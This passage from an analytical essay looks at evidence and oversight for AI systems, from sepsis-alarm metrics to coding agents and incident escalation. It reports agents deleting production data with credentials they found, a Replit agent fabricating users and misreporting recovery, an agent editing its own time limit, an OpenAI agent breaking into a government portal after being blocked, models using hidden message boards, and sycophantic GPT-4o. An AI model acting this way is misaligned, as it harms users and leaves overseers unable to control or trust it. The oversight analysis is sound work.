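| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 35 |

An executive comparing these sites by AUC would say that the model works best at MetroHealth. But a nurse there would find sepsis in one in five flagged patients, compared with about one in four in Oregon, where the AUC is lower. At MetroHealth, the model is better at separating patients with sepsis from those without it, but a smaller share of patients have it. Both conclusions are correct, but the nurse can't use AUC to tell how often a flagged patient will have sepsis.

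The workload also depends on whether one counts by stay or by hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the revised model silently on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston and analysed the results in both ways. They first judged each stay by its highest score, using the eight hours before onset for septic patients and the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked at each hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

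The hourly figures are closer to what staff experience, because staff have to respond when an alert arrives, before they know which score will be the patient's highest. These hospitals had not trained the model on their own patients, which may explain part of the poor result. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of a locally trained version, found an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions judged over eight hours.

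The 2021 results no longer describe the model used at hospitals that have switched to the revised version. But Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations used the revised model for live predictions and more than 100 still used the original.

### Averages that hide a group

The study by Dutta and colleagues covered 198,494 visits to one Massachusetts health system. The revised model had an AUC of 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who accounted for about three quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall figure was higher partly because two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and people with minor problems such as a sprained ankle are fairly easy to distinguish from septic patients.

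Age makes a similar difference. In the Boston data, the model found 62% of septic patients overall, but 67% of those over 69 and 35% of those under 34. It also wrongly flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis, but fewer than 1% of the younger ones. A nurse on a ward for older people and a nurse treating students would form different views of the alarm, and neither view would match the average. The 35% is uncertain because the youngest group had only 54 septic patients. Despite the low detection rate, the AUC for that group was 0.87, the highest of the three age groups, so an executive who asked for results by age might still have missed the problem.

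TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that Epic's separate model for children found 36% of sepsis cases in eight New York emergency departments, but 22% of cases among Black children. A hospital that serves mostly Black families could not have learned of the lower rate from the overall figure.

### Explanations built for engineers

An informatics team could use the full formula of the original Epic model to work out which scores would change, and by how much, if a laboratory changed how it reported a test. A nurse with a flagged patient could use the same formula to see how the score arose, but she would still have to guess how likely the patient is to have sepsis.

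The score itself can also mislead some of its users. It runs from 0 to 100, so it looks like a percentage, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. In their data, at most half of flagged patients had sepsis, even at thresholds that few patients reached. The score's meaning also varies between hospitals. The Michigan hospital needed a threshold of 14 to find 60% of septic patients, while Emory needed 37. An engineer can use such a scale to rank patients or adjust a threshold, but a nurse needs her own hospital's record of how often alerts with a given score were right.

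### Measures that become targets

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, because people find ways to improve the number without improving what it was supposed to track.

Suppose the executive tells the informatics team to halve the number of alerts. One easy way is to mute the alarm for eight hours after each alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the hourly AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts had silenced later ones that came closer to the onset of sepsis. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the burden on staff, but warn that it can't make alerts more accurate. The executive would see the target met, but she could no longer judge from her chart of daily alerts whether the alarm was any good.

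Hospitals can also treat having an alarm as the target. The researchers who tested the children's model warned that hospitals relying on it to satisfy screening mandates may get a false sense of security. Among children without an alert, 99% did not have sepsis, but that figure offers little reassurance because there were only 189 cases in 166,943 visits. An alarm that never went off would have scored 99.9% on the same measure.

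An alert can create some of the cases that make it look accurate. Under the definition in the 2026 four-site study, a patient counted as septic only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can turn a doubtful case into a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. It would be a greater concern in a hospital that rewarded staff for responding to alerts.

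### Conflicts between assurance needs

Besides the problems of time and understanding discussed so far, people can have reasons to prefer that others see particular evidence. *User needs for AI assurance* (2021), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, sets out who needs assurance about AI systems, meaning evidence that they meet the standards they should. It lists policymakers, regulators, executives, developers, frontline users and affected individuals, but doesn't include teams that monitor systems in use as a separate group.

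Executives need evidence that a system meets minimum standards, but they also have to convince regulators, boards, frontline staff and affected people that they are managing its risks. This creates a conflict of interest. An executive who has staked her reputation on a sepsis alarm has a reason to tell nurses about its AUC and leave out its 159 false alerts per 1,000 stays. She may even think this helps the nurses, who might stop answering the alarm if they knew how often it was wrong. But nurses who are told that the alarm is accurate and then learn its false alert rate by experience have less reason to believe what their managers tell them about the next system.

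CDEI gives two examples of conflict. The first is between reducing risk and encouraging innovation, because governments, regulators, developers and executives do not share the benefits and dangers of a new system equally. The second is over responsibility. Developers and executives may both want safe results, but each would like the other to be accountable for them. The developer says the buyer has to use the tool properly, while the buyer says the developer has to make it work. CDEI thought both might be responsible, and that regulators had not yet given the guidance needed to settle the matter.

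The dispute over the Epic model was similar. Epic said that each health system had to tune the thresholds. The researchers replied, in effect, that a hospital could choose a threshold within Epic's recommended range and still get an alarm that performed poorly. Both sides had a point, and a hospital that accepted Epic's argument needed to do its own testing. Many did not, and Wong and colleagues note in their 2026 study that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them internally. In those hospitals, the developer's score may be the only evidence available.

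## Systems designed mainly for the user

An AI agent takes a goal in plain language, breaks it into steps and carries them out using other software. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants the bug fixed, preferably without reading 40 commands or answering 40 questions, so developers try to remove interruptions. Passi and Singh note that the market often rewards smooth completion over work that people can inspect. This usually suits the user, but it works much less well for the people who monitor the system or are accountable for it.

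### What low friction hides

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to correct a customer's address. The agent searches three databases, finds a colleague's password in an old file, uses it to change the record and reports that the job is done. Only the clerk has a chance to notice, but if the screen shows only the final message, she has no reason to look further and doesn't learn about the password. The IT department doesn't either, because the database log shows an ordinary login by the colleague. If the customer later complains that somebody changed the wrong record, the manager who has to explain it may find that the log names the wrong person.

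Passi and Singh point out that a user who delegates a task to an agent also delegates the choice of method. Their example is the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran past the testers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished experiment would not have known that the limit had failed.

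### The case for leaving users in control

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users, "you're always in control". ChatGPT would ask permission before taking consequential actions, and the user could interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task.

There is a good case for designing oversight mainly for the user. She knows what she wants better than a monitoring team does, and she is already there when the agent acts. If an agent is about to buy her a plane ticket, a prompt showing the price and dates gives her what she needs to approve or reject the purchase.

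But the arrangement works only if the agent asks before the harmful step, the user reads and understands the question, and the stop button works in time. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. She told it to suggest deletions but take no action until she approved. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but it kept going until she shut the program down by hand.

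Huang's main objection is that users approve single operations, while the harm often comes from the whole sequence. A log might show 47 approvals but not their combined effect. For example, a user might sensibly approve stopping a service, removing its old storage and creating new storage, without realising that the old storage held the only copy of her data.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.

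According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live production database that customers depended on. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups Railway kept with the volume. The most recent backup Crane could still find was three months old.

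**Who granted access.** The agent used a token, a kind of password for software, that it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes, and that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Railway disputes the second claim. In the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

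A narrower token might not have saved the database. Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention any limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. A token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the live site's data.

Some people on social media said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. He is right that nobody decided to let the agent delete the database. But the agent could read a token he had stored, and that token allowed it to delete the database, so the critics are partly right too.

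Crane was at his computer during the deletion. He said in an interview for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) that he watched the nine seconds pass and realised something was wrong when he started getting texts about systems going down. Railway's software received a request with a valid token and treated it like one from any automated script. The session log, which Crane later went through on screen for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, was useful for working out what had happened, but nobody could have read it in time to prevent the deletion.

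Once the agent had sent the request, nobody could realistically have stopped it. Crane had given the agent safety rules, and Cursor had instructed it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but nothing enforced these written instructions. American Legal Blogger's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue Guardrails Were Never There* (2026) points out that the agent's configuration did not require a person to approve irreversible commands.

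An approval prompt might have helped, because the command contained "volumeDelete". But Aquino reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production, so Crane could have read the prompt and still thought the deletion was harmless.

A delay would have been a better safeguard. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, so the customer could change his mind. But it erased the volume immediately if software sent the same request directly. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the dashboard's delay would have left him nearly two days to stop the deletion.

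Crane was the one who answered to customers. The next morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the company restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane confirmed this. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to requests sent by software. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report includes no reply from either.

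Crane was the user, the operator and the accountable decision-maker at once. As a user, he had some reason to rely on the agent, since he was paying for a leading model and had configured it as its sellers advised. As an operator, he could not have noticed the failure and stopped it in nine seconds. As a decision-maker, he didn't know what his token could do or where his backups were, although Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News. He would have learned that they weren't if he had practised restoring the database without that volume.

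Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. Passi and Singh warn that explanations a model produces after the fact are often incomplete or wrong, so the session log is better evidence.

Huang recounts a similar case from 2025, first reported in Fortune. An investor spent days building software with an agent from the company Replit and wrote his most important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and made up 4,000 users. It then told him, falsely, that he could not recover the data. Crane at least found out quickly that his data was gone, whereas the investor was relying on the agent both to do the work and to tell him about the damage. Such deletions have continued. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*,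 reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### How often users approve what an agent asks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%.

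A high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, which is more telling. They may often reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, but they must at least be reading the plans.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a program that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

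| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Having the testers review every command as well would have raised that to only 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, fewer than the 16 expected if the two made their mistakes independently.

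The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. But developers had often presented the prompt as the main safeguard, and Anthropic's own data suggests it stops few dangerous commands.

Many users turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files.

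People tend to approve fewer steps one by one as they gain experience. In a February 2026 study of how people use its agents, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to Resilient Cyber. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust but adds, in a caveat that appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may be changing a default they never liked. People who dislike being interrupted may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

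Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with interruptions rising from 5% to about 9% of turns, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of approving each step, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* also suggests. This is a sensible way to catch an agent that spends half an hour on the wrong approach, but it would not catch a deletion that takes nine seconds.

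Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. The manual sessions may have included more dangerous work, since Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

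### AI tools the employer doesn't know about

An employee who uses an AI tool without permission creates the same gap for a whole organisation. Suppose a nurse pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot on her own phone and gets a draft discharge letter in one minute instead of twenty. The hospital's informatics team can't monitor a tool it doesn't know about, and the executive may tell her board that the hospital uses three AI systems when staff use thirty. If the letter gives the wrong dose, the nurse is the only person who could have caught the mistake, and an inquiry may find no record of how it happened.

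Using the tool may make sense for the nurse but not for the hospital, because she bears only part of the loss from a mistake, just as she does when checking an output. If the hospital takes six months to approve a similar tool, she has even more reason not to wait. The main effect of a ban may be that she keeps using the tool without mentioning it.

Unsanctioned use is hard to count, because surveys depend on people admitting to it and an employer's network logs don't cover personal phones. Many organisations seem unable to track even the agents they chose to deploy, so they are unlikely to do better with agents they don't know about. Huang cites figures showing that nearly 80% of organisations using autonomous AI cannot trace in real time what it is doing or who is responsible, and that only 28% can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor. These figures are second-hand, so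 they are a rough guide at best.

Employees can also use an approved tool in an unapproved way. An executive who buys a coding agent because it asks permission for every action may believe a person checks each command, while some of her engineers have turned the prompts off. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were moving towards bypassing the checks entirely. Administrators can set the default mode centrally, as Garner Health did for all 550 employees. The executive then at least knows which mode her staff start in.

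### What monitoring and friction cost

An organisation could respond by recording everything its staff do with AI, but this would intrude on their privacy. A full record of an employee's conversations with an assistant includes her bad drafts, her mistakes and perhaps questions about her health. If the assistant can read her email, the record also includes messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. Staff who know that a manager can read everything may switch to personal accounts, which the organisation cannot monitor.

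Privacy also limits what developers can learn. Anthropic drew its figures on harmful sessions only from users who had agreed to let it use their data. It was right to respect users' choices, but those who agreed may differ from those who didn't.

An organisation can often learn what it needs from a record of actions, without reading the conversations behind them. At PocketOS, an operator who was notified immediately that a particular token had deleted a production volume would have known what to investigate, without seeing anything Crane had typed. Such records still show when people work and how much they do, so they do not fully protect users' privacy.

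Friction takes up the time that people bought the tool to save. Anthropic reports that people who use auto mode at organisations submit about 25% more code changes, though keen users may have been more productive anyway. Passi and Singh, who want more friction, accept that an agent loses much of its value if somebody has to review every action. Information Age describes a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders by the security company Rubrik, in which roughly 86% said that overseeing agents manually took more work than the agents saved. Rubrik sells protection against AI failures, but the complaint is plausible.

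Suppose an agent asks a programmer for permission 100 times a day, each prompt takes ten seconds to read, and one command in 100,000 would be disastrous. She will face such a command about once in 1,000 working days, after spending about 278 hours reading prompts. If she catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, she reads prompts for about 2,040 hours per disaster prevented. At $50 an hour, that time costs about $102,000, so the prompts are worthwhile only if a disaster costs more than that.

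If the agent asks the user only before irreversible commands, and these make up one command in 100, the cost per disaster prevented falls to about $1,000, or less if she reads the rarer prompts more carefully. Keeping deleted data for 48 hours before erasing it costs even less, because it takes almost none of the user's time unless she needs to undo a deletion.

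## Systems designed mainly for the monitoring team

At PocketOS, the only person watching the agent was its user. Larger organisations employ specialists to watch, and give them logs, dashboards and ticket queues for finding and fixing faults. These tools often do much less to alert somebody who can stop a project or warn the people it affects. A warning can then stay with technical staff for weeks without reaching the person who will have to answer for the fault.

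Suppose the hospital's informatics team finds that the sepsis alarm now catches 45% of septic patients on one ward, down from 60%. An analyst opens a ticket, labels it "model drift, medium priority" and writes to the vendor. She has followed the team's procedure, but nobody reading the label would learn that the alarm now misses 15 more of every 100 septic patients on the ward. The nurses there carry on as before, and the executive renews the contract that week.

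The ticket went no further because the analyst classed the problem as technical. It could also have stalled because the procedure reads "inform management" without naming anyone, so each team member assumes a colleague has done it. If the executive does hear about the ward, she can at least make a decision. She may weigh the news against a chart showing that the hospital as a whole is finding more cases and decide, perhaps wrongly, to do nothing.

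### The Medicare portal breach

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's universal health insurance scheme, Medicare, had a website where researchers could look up aggregate statistics on health spending. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, without the safeguards its public models usually have, by having it research spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent first used the site normally and then, in the words of deputy prime minister Richard Marles, chose to "scale the fence" when the site blocked its access to some information.

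OpenAI's security team later explained that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The table combines Information Age's timeline of those messages with the dates ministers gave in September. Dates are Australian, so events in the early morning of 19 June happened on 18 June in the United States.

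| Date in 2026 | Who learned of it | What they knew or did | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | Nobody, as far as is known | The agent got into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | Recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | Nobody yet | OpenAI's email reached a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity team | Found the email and began triage | 84 |
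| 14 September | Some of the agency's technology executives | Heard of "a potential vulnerability" | 87 |
| 15 September | More executives and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency | Staff confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline at 6pm | 88 |
| 17 September | Gallagher and her senior advisers | Gallagher asked for an urgent meeting | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator | Heard of the breach from Gallagher's office and other officials | 92 |
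| 22 September | Officials | OpenAI gave them a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The public | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach | 97 |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. The tabled documents date the breach to June. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* dates it to 18 July, which would make OpenAI's delay look a month shorter.

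### Why OpenAI took 83 days

OpenAI's staff seem not to have known about the breach for up to 54 days. The security team found it in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, which OpenAI began after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. During those weeks OpenAI failed to meet the operator's trust condition, because nobody had noticed what was in its record of the agent's actions.

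The delay after that is harder to excuse. OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August, so it waited 29 to 40 days to send the email. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the affected organisations, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). When a committee member asked why OpenAI had not gone directly to ministers, Kwon said people were thinking of the breach "as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which he called "not good enough" (KBC's *OpenAI admits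 response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

Waiting can be reasonable, because a company that reports every suspicion wastes other people's time and may teach them to ignore its reports. But waiting is also risky. The hole in the portal stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI had recorded it, and anyone else could have found it. Suppose a suspicion has an even chance of being mistaken, and a mistaken report wastes $5,000 of the agency's time. Suppose also that if the hole is real, there is one chance in 1,000 each day that an attacker finds it and does $1 million of damage. Waiting until the facts are certain saves $2,500 on average, but each day of waiting adds about $500 of expected damage. On these invented figures, waiting for up to five days would have been reasonable, but a wait of 29 days adds more than $14,000 of expected damage.

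Services Australia was also well placed to do some of the validation. Its staff started work on the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability by the next day. They were helped by OpenAI's description of where to look, but OpenAI could have sent a rough version of it in August.

OpenAI's staff saw the problem as a "security vulnerability", as their email called it, so they sent it to the kind of address where security researchers normally report holes in websites. That would have been the right place for an outsider who had only spotted the hole. But OpenAI's own agent had gone through it, so the Australian government also needed to know who had been inside, what they had taken and whether they had visited other agencies. A person who reads vulnerability reports has no particular authority to deal with any of that.

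It is unclear when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, found out. Reports that nobody told him before he met the Australian government are unconfirmed, and Kwon's testimony, as journalists reported it, doesn't settle whether they are true. Altman knew by 23 September, New York time, because Albanese complained to him by phone before announcing the breach that day. He declined to appear at the hearing and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If the reports are true, the warning also failed to reach the top of OpenAI. But even if Altman had known since August, somebody at OpenAI still let the email go to a public inbox a month later.

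### The same gap at Services Australia

Services Australia did not detect the breach itself. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it.

The email then sat in the inbox for 35.5 hours before anyone found it. The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* says the agency checked that inbox only once a day, but a check every 24 hours would have found the email by early Friday morning rather than on Friday afternoon. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security operations centre whose staff could have dealt with the report, but it had no arrangement for getting the report to them. Staff started their initial validation on Monday, after the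 weekend.

The technical work went fairly well from then on. The agency's staff confirmed the hole on Tuesday and agreed with executives to take the portal offline that evening. They did not wait for a minister's permission, and an operator shouldn't when a pause does little harm and the risk is real.

They were slower to tell the people who would have to explain the breach. On Tuesday the agency escalated the incident internally but marked it as "low" impact. That was a fair description of the damage. Marles later called the impact relatively minor, and said the information the agent saw had since become public. But a rating based on damage to data leaves out most of what made the breach important to ministers. An American company's AI agent had entered a government computer system without permission, nobody in the government had noticed, and the company had known for about a month.

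The next day, staff decided that Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, would raise the breach with Gallagher's office at a "regular catchup". When he did, the minister asked for an urgent formal meeting. She and the agency had roughly the same facts, but she had to think about what parliament and the public would ask her.

The written submission sent to her office on Friday called the incident low impact again and stated that it had no regulatory implications, but warned about media attention. Within a week the government had set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the breach was a crime.

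On Saturday 19 September, a staffer in Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute. McDonald replied that it had not, because it had first focused on verifying the problem, limiting the damage and searching for further intrusions. The staffer suggested contacting the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". McDonald was describing an operator's job and the staffer an accountable decision-maker's, and both were right about their own jobs. Contacting the institute had not come up earlier because the agency had treated the breach as McDonald's problem for the first week.

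Poor escalation explains only part of the nine days. An agency that sent every tip from the public to the prime minister's office would bury the important ones. The inbox, the weekend and confirming the hole took up about five days, and the other four passed after staff had confirmed it.

Those four days could have mattered because Services Australia could repair its own website, but asking every other agency to check theirs took someone with wider authority. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data, including some that was not public, in at least five federal and state government websites. Officials also lacked a clear picture of what the agent had done until OpenAI's technical briefing, 12 days after the email. The Australian Signals Directorate had arranged that call on 17 September, to take place on 22 September. A minister who had known on the 15th might have arranged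 it sooner.

### The GPT-4o update

In the Medicare case, the warning reached senior people too late. In April 2025, the people at OpenAI deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, already had a warning and went ahead anyway. OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, describes the decision.

The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April, made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI attributed this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

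Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model and an A/B test, in which it gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Both looked good. Some experts who tried the model by hand for OpenAI said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the experts' vague concern and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

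The A/B results deserved less weight than they got, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose one update in ten makes a model seriously sycophantic, and A/B tests go well for 90% of sound updates and 80% of sycophantic ones. A good A/B result then lowers the chance of serious sycophancy only from 10% to 9%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of sound ones, their unease raises the chance from 9% to 37%, so a vague warning can be more useful to a decision-maker than a precise measurement of what users like.

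But this depends on how often the testers doubt updates that are fine. If they also had doubts about half of those, their doubts would raise the chance of a problem only to about 11%, and OpenAI would have been right to discount them. The people who approve a release can tell these situations apart only if someone has recorded past doubts and whether they proved right.

OpenAI spent the weekend watching how people used the new version, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, three days after the release. It could move that fast because users had seen the problem and were complaining publicly. The Medicare agent had no users to complain, so noticing a problem depended on OpenAI's staff reading its records.

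OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes deal with the right fault. But the post-mortem attributes the decision to "we" without identifying the person who made it, so outsiders can't tell who would have to apply the new rule.

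### What OpenAI's leaders knew about Hugging Face

Less is known about who knew what during the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the attack, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI told the public in late July. These dates don't show when individual employees first saw signs of trouble, or when they told anyone senior.

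An outside review did not settle this either. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. According to MeriTalk (2026), they looked mainly at activity between 7 and 13 July and did not review OpenAI's own investigation or determine when the company learned what the agents were doing. METR noted that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. If an employee had noticed the boards then, OpenAI would have had about two months to act, but METR did not establish that anyone had.

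Josh Hawley, who chairs a US Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September that there was evidence "OpenAI knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the evaluations continue. He cited METR's assessment, which does not go that far, and acknowledged its limited scope. His letter is therefore an accusation to investigate rather than a finding.

Hawley asked for a timestamped timeline of the agents' unusual behaviour and of OpenAI's efforts to contain it. He also asked why OpenAI continued its evaluations after earlier signs of unauthorised activity, and why the outside reviewers had only limited access to some records and models. He requested internal communications, logs and incident records, and set a deadline of 1 October. The communications would probably be the most useful part, because they could show that somebody had seen a warning sign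 and whom they told, whereas an agent's log can show only when the sign existed.

### OpenAI's disclosure deadlines

On 16 September, OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. The company then has six business days to publicly report a case that is ready for disclosure, or 12 if the case needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, will take longer. OpenAI can publish an initial notice before an investigation is complete, but security and legal obligations may delay the details.

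If OpenAI had applied these deadlines from 12 August, it would have published a simple case by 20 August and one needing a minor investigation by 28 August. It took about 20 business days to send the email. But the Medicare breach would probably have been a complex case because it involved another organisation, and Fried and Sabin report no fixed deadline for complex cases. The deadlines are therefore clearest for the cases where delay is least likely to hurt an outsider.

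They are also deadlines for telling the public, not the organisation affected. Services Australia wanted to hear about the breach quickly but was in no hurry for others to hear about it. After reading about the new procedure on 18 September, one of Gallagher's staff asked McDonald whether OpenAI would report the Medicare breach publicly. McDonald said he would seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without the agency's consent. A victim may need time to fix a vulnerability before strangers learn about it, so a company that has to publish within six days should notify the victim well before then.

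The procedure does let an employee go to senior leadership if she thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident and her colleagues overrule her. That would help in a case like GPT-4o, where people disagreed. It would have helped less in the Medicare case if, as Kwon's account suggests, the staff involved agreed that the matter was technical. No one would then have been overruled and had a reason to go to senior leadership.

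The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed with the procedure also show that a warning can come many months after the event. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the disclosure. In one case, models had used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange answers between training runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards. Kwon later told the Australian committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, and conceded that it should have talked to more people about how to disclose such incidents well.

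### Results since September

By the October hearing, OpenAI had gone further than its September procedure. Kwon said it would now notify an affected organisation at once, even if it did not fully understand what had happened. It had also begun to monitor models in training in real time, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. The monitoring is the more important change, because as many as 54 of the 83 days in the Medicare case passed before OpenAI's staff recorded anything. A deadline that starts when an employee flags a case can't shorten that part of the delay.

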